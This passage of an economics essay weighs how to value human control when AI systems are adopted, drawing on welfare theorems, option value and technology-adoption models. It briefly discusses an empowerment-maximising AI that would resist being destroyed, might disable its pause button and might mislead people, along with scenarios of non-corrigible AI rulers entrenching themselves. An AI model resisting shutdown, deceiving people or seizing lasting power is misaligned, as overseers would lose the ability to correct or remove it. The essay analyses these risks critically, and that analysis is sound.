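Since no policy can guarantee that people stay in control, a realistic version would limit the probability of losing it. Such a limit can give bad results for policies near it. Suppose the limit is 5 percent. One policy carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction and a 6 percent risk of disempowerment, and another carries a 4 percent risk of each. The limit rules out the first policy, so the planner chooses the second and multiplies the risk of extinction by 40. Under the δ + κλ rule, that choice makes sense only if disempowerment is almost twice as bad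 as extinction. The limit also gives no weight to a 4.9 percent risk of disempowerment, because that risk falls below it.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, for example, ranks human control above capability. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. In *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

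A strict ranking is more restrictive than a floor because no gain in capability can justify any loss of control, however much control people have. This is reasonable for a single model, where obeying usually means one failed task at worst, but for a whole society it would forbid almost any delegation. The code also restricts how models behave without limiting how much people depend on them. A government could use only models that accept shutdown and still be unable to shut them down because nobody else could run the power grid.

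In principle, I think it is best to combine a floor set safely above the threshold with a price on any loss of control above the floor.

### Autonomy rights in a market

Perrier allows for both pricing and protection in a model of a market economy. The model is a version of the First Welfare Theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In Perrier's version, a person's welfare is

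W(x, r, s),

where x is the goods they consume, r is their autonomy rights, and s is the state of society's institutions. People can trade some rights at a price. Others are assigned to them or protected by institutions.

The theorem requires a price, an assignment or protection for every right that affects welfare. Society must settle beforehand whose welfare counts, including whether any AI systems' does. AI delegates must choose as the people they act for would want, or the market must account for the difference. Nobody may manipulate other people's preferences without paying compensation or answering to some authority, and buyers must be able to verify what they are buying. The usual assumptions about markets also apply, for example that nobody is powerful enough to set prices. The proof is the standard one, with rights added to the shopping basket:

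1. Suppose some other feasible outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off.
2. That person's new basket of goods and rights must cost more than the old one, or they would already have chosen it. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one.
3. All the new baskets together therefore cost more than the old ones.
4. At market prices, however, the economy is already producing the most valuable total it can. The other outcome is therefore not feasible.

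Perrier also gives an upper limit on the harm from a delegate with slightly wrong goals. If an AI shopping assistant's score for any basket differs from its owner's true welfare by at most 0.1, the basket it chooses gives the owner at most 0.2 less welfare than the best one available. This limit applies to the quality of the assistant's choices, not to whether the owner could dismiss it.

The theorem has limited bearing on the test case because it compares only outcomes with the same institutions and the same assigned and protected rights. If AI rulers assign everyone zero political control, a market under their rule can still meet all the theorem's conditions and count as efficient. Perrier states that an efficient outcome under one set of institutions may be worse than an outcome possible under another, but the theorem does not rank the two.

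An extension could bring institutions into the comparison by charging each person their own price for a shared good, equal to what a little more of it is worth to them. This pricing suits control over the government because everyone shares it. But people would have to reveal honestly what control is worth to them, and anyone who understated it would pay less.

### Giving AI systems a measure of human power

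Another approach builds human control into the goals of AI systems themselves. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that tries to increase people's power without guessing what they want. For every goal g that a person might have, the system estimates the probability V(g) that they could reach it, allowing for human mistakes. The person's power in bits is

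W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Someone who can reliably reach any of eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible goals, is worth 0 bits.

In a computer simulation, a locked door separated a simulated human from a goal that the AI system did not know. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the simulation contained only one person in a very small space.

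The system combines people's power, W, by adding up 2^(−ξW) over everyone, and tries to keep the total low. This gives most weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1, the value used in the simulation, no gain to one other person who had at least as much power can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two others could. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that, in general, this protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

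The measure would probably rank the test case above today. If tenfold wealth let a woman choose reliably among 1,000 ways of life instead of 10, her power would rise by 6.6 bits. Losing one vote among 100 million would reduce it very little. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring what groups can achieve together. A majority that could choose among four governments would lose 2 bits if it lost that choice. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the group's loss of 2 bits against each member's gain of 6.6.

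The system might even cause the test case itself. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, since that would permanently end its help. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might also disable the pause button. It might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham list these problems and call for independent attempts to break the design. They also avoid having the system maximise the measure fully, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. In their later paper, they add that a system could instead treat the measure as a constraint, so that human power must not fall, but they warn that there might be no available action that satisfies it.

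### Measuring control

For a growth model, h should measure what people can do together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the useful point that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component of a system. Counting how many decisions humans make by hand would therefore understate their control. A better measure is

h = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance of decision i, with all the weights adding to 1, and pᵢ is the probability that people who answer to the public could reverse it within, say, a year. Drills of the kind described for freedom indices could supply the probabilities. The share of public spending or the number of people affected could supply the weights.

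Even a perfect set of drills would leave it uncertain how the value of control changes with h. If people can reverse half of all important decisions, h is 0.5, but they might feel they had lost most of the value of control if the other half included decisions about the police and the army. Replacing h with h² would leave 0 and 1 unchanged but raise the loss at h = 0.5 from half the control term to three quarters. A survey could settle this by asking people what they would give up to avoid several concretely described partial losses, as well as a total loss.

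Once h affects budgets or permits, governments and companies have a reason to inflate it. They could split one reversible decision about parks into twenty, or let officials reverse anything except the choices that keep the system in place. Weighting decisions by spending would miss some of this manipulation, because changing who commands an automated police force might cost very little. Letting opposition parties pick the decisions for each drill would make cheating harder, as would making some drills indistinguishable from real orders.

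Measurement error matters most near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25 and estimates of h have a standard error of 0.05, a society with a measured h of 0.25 is as likely to be below the threshold as above it. If the floor for measured h were set at 0.35, a society right at the floor would have about a 2 percent chance of being below the threshold.

### When κ is a guess

Any value of κ is a guess, including the zero implied by leaving control out of the model. No experiment has put anyone in the test case, and estimates based on smaller losses range from about 2 percent to more than 10 percent.

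Jones faced the same problem with extinction risk. He calls the annual risks in his simpler model "completely made up", and in his main model he avoids choosing one by calculating the highest risk the planner would accept. An evaluator can do the same with κ and report the value at which the decision flips:

κ_flip = (cutoff − δ) / λ.

Readers can then compare that value with their own view of what control is worth.

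The table gives the flip value for several combinations of risks.

| Assumptions | Cutoff | λ = 10%, no extinction risk | λ = 50%, no extinction risk | λ = 30%, extinction risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.19 | 0.04 | Already rejected |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| γ = 3, half the mortality | 26.5% | Above 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| γ = 2, half the mortality | 29% | Above 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
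| Near log utility | 35% | Above 1 | 0.70 | Above 1 |

If the flip value is above 1, the planner adopts AI unless disempowerment is worse than death, so readers who disagree about κ can still agree on the decision. If the flip value is 0.10, it falls within the range of the estimates, and the decision depends on a judgment about how much control is worth.

The flip value also depends on what AI is compared with. It is high in the rows with halved mortality because those rows compare AI with no AI, so rejecting AI also means giving up longer lives. Suppose the choice is between the fast and slow paths, both of which halve mortality, and only the fast path carries a 30 percent risk of immediate disempowerment. At γ = 2, the fast path's extra growth justifies at most a 1.5 percent risk of extinction. The flip value falls from 0.97 to about 0.05, roughly half of what the 2023 survey implies,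 so a planner who accepted the survey's estimate would choose the slow path.

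## Pricing the loss of the ability to change course

A society that cannot change its institutions or values cannot correct mistakes in them. Two worlds may have the same laws, incomes and satisfaction today, but if the laws might turn out to be wrong, the world whose people can still revise them is worth more. Economists call this difference option value. It comes from being able to change course after learning more, and does not depend on anyone liking control for its own sake.

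### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The idea of pricing the loss of the ability to change course comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model, in which a government can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. The government cannot undo development, and it learns the future benefits of each choice only when the second period begins.

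Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 60, while preservation will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so a government that works with averages expects at most 60 and sees no reason to wait. But a government that waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which gives an average of 80. The option value is the difference of 20:

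option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E is the average over what the government might learn. The government should develop at once only if doing so brings more than 20 extra in the first period. Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Fisher points out that it does not require any dislike of risk. It does require learning, since a government that learned nothing by waiting would face the same choice with the same information.

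Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that it can also disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information, as with the release of genetically modified organisms. A trial that people can end would provide much of the information about how well AI systems govern, which weakens the similar argument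 that people can learn this only by committing to AI government.

### Kreps and uncertain tastes

Arrow and Fisher's government knows what it wants and is unsure only of the facts. People may also be unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. He makes two main assumptions. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and if adding an option does not improve a menu, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first does not help either. Kreps proved that anyone whose choices fit these assumptions behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by

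V(A) = Σ pₛ · max uₛ(x), with the maximum taken over every option x in menu A,

where pₛ is the probability of having tastes s and uₛ is utility under those tastes.

Suppose a voter has a 70 percent chance of keeping her present tastes. Constitution A scores 10 under those tastes and 2 under the tastes she might acquire, while constitution B scores 6 and 9. Being stuck with A is worth 7.6 to her and being stuck with B is worth 6.9, but being able to choose later is worth 9.7. If she lives under A today, an observer would see no difference between the world where she is stuck and the world where she can choose.

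Her choices alone would not reveal how likely she thinks her tastes are to change, because a small chance of a large benefit can lead to the same choices as a large chance of a small one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model so that choices do reveal which future tastes a person has in mind. The extended model also lets people sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as someone who fears temptation might. A society that bars future majorities from reviving slavery also prefers a smaller menu.

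### A locked-in order and a revisable one

Suppose a locked-in order is worth 100 if today's values are right and 40 if they are wrong. If the probability that they are right is 0.7, the order is worth 82 on average. A revisable order costs 5 in every case, because elections, public debate and reversible institutions use up time and money. If today's values are wrong, people correct them with probability q. The revisable order is therefore worth

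0.7 · 95 + 0.3 · [95q + 35(1 − q)] = 77 + 18q.

It beats the locked-in order when q is above 5/18, or about 0.28. With q at 0.6 it is worth 87.8.

A score based on current consumption or satisfaction would include only the 5 points lost by keeping the order revisable. People in both worlds judge their lives by today's values, so the locked-in order scores 100 and the revisable one 95, whatever q is. The 60 points at stake if those values are wrong may never appear in the score. For example, if today's values gave too little weight to animal suffering, the harm would fall on animals, which no consumption survey covers.

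Values can be "wrong" in the sense that people would reject them if they knew more and had time to reflect. This sense doesn't require moral truths that exist independently of what people think. Someone who thinks later generations will have different tastes, no better than ours, can still use Kreps's formula, but only if they give those tastes some weight.

The result depends heavily on how confident people are in their values. If the probability of error is 10 percent instead of 30, q has to exceed 0.83, and below about 8 percent revisability is never worthwhile. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, gives a reason to doubt such confidence. Past generations thought they knew what a perfect society would look like, and many of their utopias now look appalling.

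Slow corrections are also worth less. If people take 50 years to correct an error, a planner who discounts at 2 percent a year recovers only 37 percent of the lost value, and q has to exceed about 0.76. A planner who gives future centuries full weight loses almost nothing from the delay.

### What determines whether people correct an error

To correct an error, people have to notice it, those with the power to fix it have to agree to do so, and the change has to be an improvement. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, q is about 0.34, which is barely enough to justify the cost in the example.

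A ruling clique can revise its order but has little reason to correct errors that benefit its members. AI rulers might revise their goals unprompted, but if they do not, nobody can make them, as with the non-corrigible AI that Growiec and Prettner describe. A short period of unaccountable rule also does not guarantee that power will return to the public. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who can entrench themselves briefly use that time to entrench themselves for longer. An evaluator should therefore not assign a high q to a regime merely because its rulers promise to step down.

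In the variant of the test case where nobody rules but values never change, people keep the legal power to revise everything, so a measure of political control shows no loss. But q could still be close to zero, because if parents choose their children's values, few people will grow up able to see what their parents missed. Option value therefore captures a harm that the control term leaves out.

The online post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* makes the related point that delay is worth little if people will later face the same decision with no better information. Whether they will know more depends on present institutions. A free press and independent researchers make errors easier to notice. So do neighbouring societies that do things differently, which would no longer exist under a single world order.

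In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes giving citizens access to superintelligent advisers, which could help them keep democratic power widely distributed. Such advisers might also notice unnoticed contradictions in people's values. But if every adviser came from the same company and had learned the same values, they would probably share the same blind spots. They could even lower q by persuading doubters that nothing was wrong. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to the advisers' independence from the rulers and from one another than to their capability.

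### How fast to adopt a technology that may be hard to abandon

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the logic of irreversibility to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Their examples of harm include mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy.

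If both technologies are equally productive at the start, a sector should switch when

N − O > m·a·s · [O / (r − g_O) + (D − 1)N / (r − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. A disaster is coming with probability m and, if so, arrives at rate a. The chance that the sector will be stuck is s, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's forgone output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. If sectors could always switch back, s would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

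Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent. A disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times output. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Their formula implies that after 30 years about 29 percent of sectors should have switched in the first case, but only about 14 percent in the second.

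Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the harm is greater in a sector that is stuck with a faster-growing technology. More of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The model has limits that matter for the test case. It assumes people are neutral towards risk. Its totals are finite only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example, so it cannot handle the growth of 10 or 30 percent a year in the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner. It measures damage in output, so a loss of control counts only if someone expresses it as lost output. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have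 switched. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour experiments in a few sectors, or might itself raise the risk.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. If the danger is a permanent loss of control, the police and the army would presumably be among the last to adopt it.

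### Laws that expire

MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy and delaying decisions about who owns resources in space. His most practical proposal is to have major new laws and institutions expire on a set date unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that if AI speeds up change so much that 20 years is too long, a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

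MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This example is encouraging, but no Intelsat member could use the interim period to make itself impossible to remove. An AI system or a world government might be able to, so a temporary grant of power to either would need a way to enforce the expiry date. MacAskill presents his proposals as unvetted ideas, some of which may prove harmful.

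### When keeping options open is a mistake

People can also use their freedom to abandon good values. MacAskill and Ord once proposed a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity would debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this might be dangerous if present values are partly the result of luck, since a thousand years of change could undo moral progress. MacAskill replied that moral change is not random, because good arguments influence it, though he thinks only weakly.

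To include this danger in the example, let e be the probability that people replace right values with wrong ones. The revisable order is then worth

77 + 18q − 42e.

If people are as likely to spoil right values as to correct wrong ones, e equals q and the locked-in order is always better, because today's values are more likely to be right than wrong and revision therefore has more chances to do harm than good. Even without the cost of 5, q would have to be at least 2.3 times e, so it might not be enough for good arguments to have a weak influence. The requirement is much lower for someone who thinks today's values have only an even chance of being right. In that case, revisability is better whenever q exceeds e by more than one sixth.

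Some commitments should be very hard to reverse. If the probability that a ban on slavery is wrong is one in a thousand, the power to repeal it is worth at most 0.06 points in the example, far less than the points lost by keeping that power, and repeal could do enormous harm. But most constitutional rights are less certain than that, and requiring a large majority to change them may be better than requiring a simple majority or permanently banning changes. If such a rule lowers q from 0.6 to 0.5 and e from 0.1 to 0.02, the revisable order's value rises from 83.6 to 85.2.

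A permanent commitment can also protect the ability to change everything else. Free speech and regular elections raise q for other laws, which is a reason to entrench them. MacAskill accepts this, and his features of a good intermediate society include enough stability that no one can easily overturn such arrangements. He also writes, in a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values.

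A harder objection is that a society that refuses to commit may lose to a rival that does not. MacAskill concedes that if the United States slowed its AI development, China could speed up. Suppose that staying open carries a probability w that a worse actor locks in an order worth only 20. With q at 0.6 and e at zero, the revisable order is worth

87.8(1 − w) + 20w,

which is less than 82 if w is above about 8.6 percent. So a fairly small risk from a rival can justify lock-in. But the comparison assumes that the attempt at lock-in succeeds. If rivals respond by racing to get there first, the attempt carries a similar risk, and if w is the same in both cases, staying open wins again. MacAskill also thinks the leaders of both countries would prefer to avoid an economy that doubles every six months, and that repeated dealings would make it easier for them to cooperate. The argument from a worse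 rival deserves suspicion in any case, because each side can use it to justify locking in its own values.

### Counting option value twice

A planner who deducts a control share κ from the locked-in order and then adds option value may count the same loss twice, depending on where κ came from. The survey in Brazil, France and the United States implied a κ of about 10 percent, but some participants may have wanted elections because voters can remove a bad government and reverse its mistakes. If so, that κ already includes some option value.

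With q at 0.6, the ability to correct errors is worth 10.8 points before subtracting its cost. A κ of 10 percent lowers the value of the locked-in order by another 8.2 points, so a planner who counts both would give up as much as 19 points to keep the order revisable. If half of κ already reflects error correction, the planner should give up at most 14.9 points.

The laboratory premium of about 2 percent covers only the value of deciding for its own sake, so a planner can add option value to it. A survey could isolate that same value by telling participants that the unelected government will always adopt the laws citizens would choose after learning more. The amount they would still pay for elections would be the κ to combine with option value.
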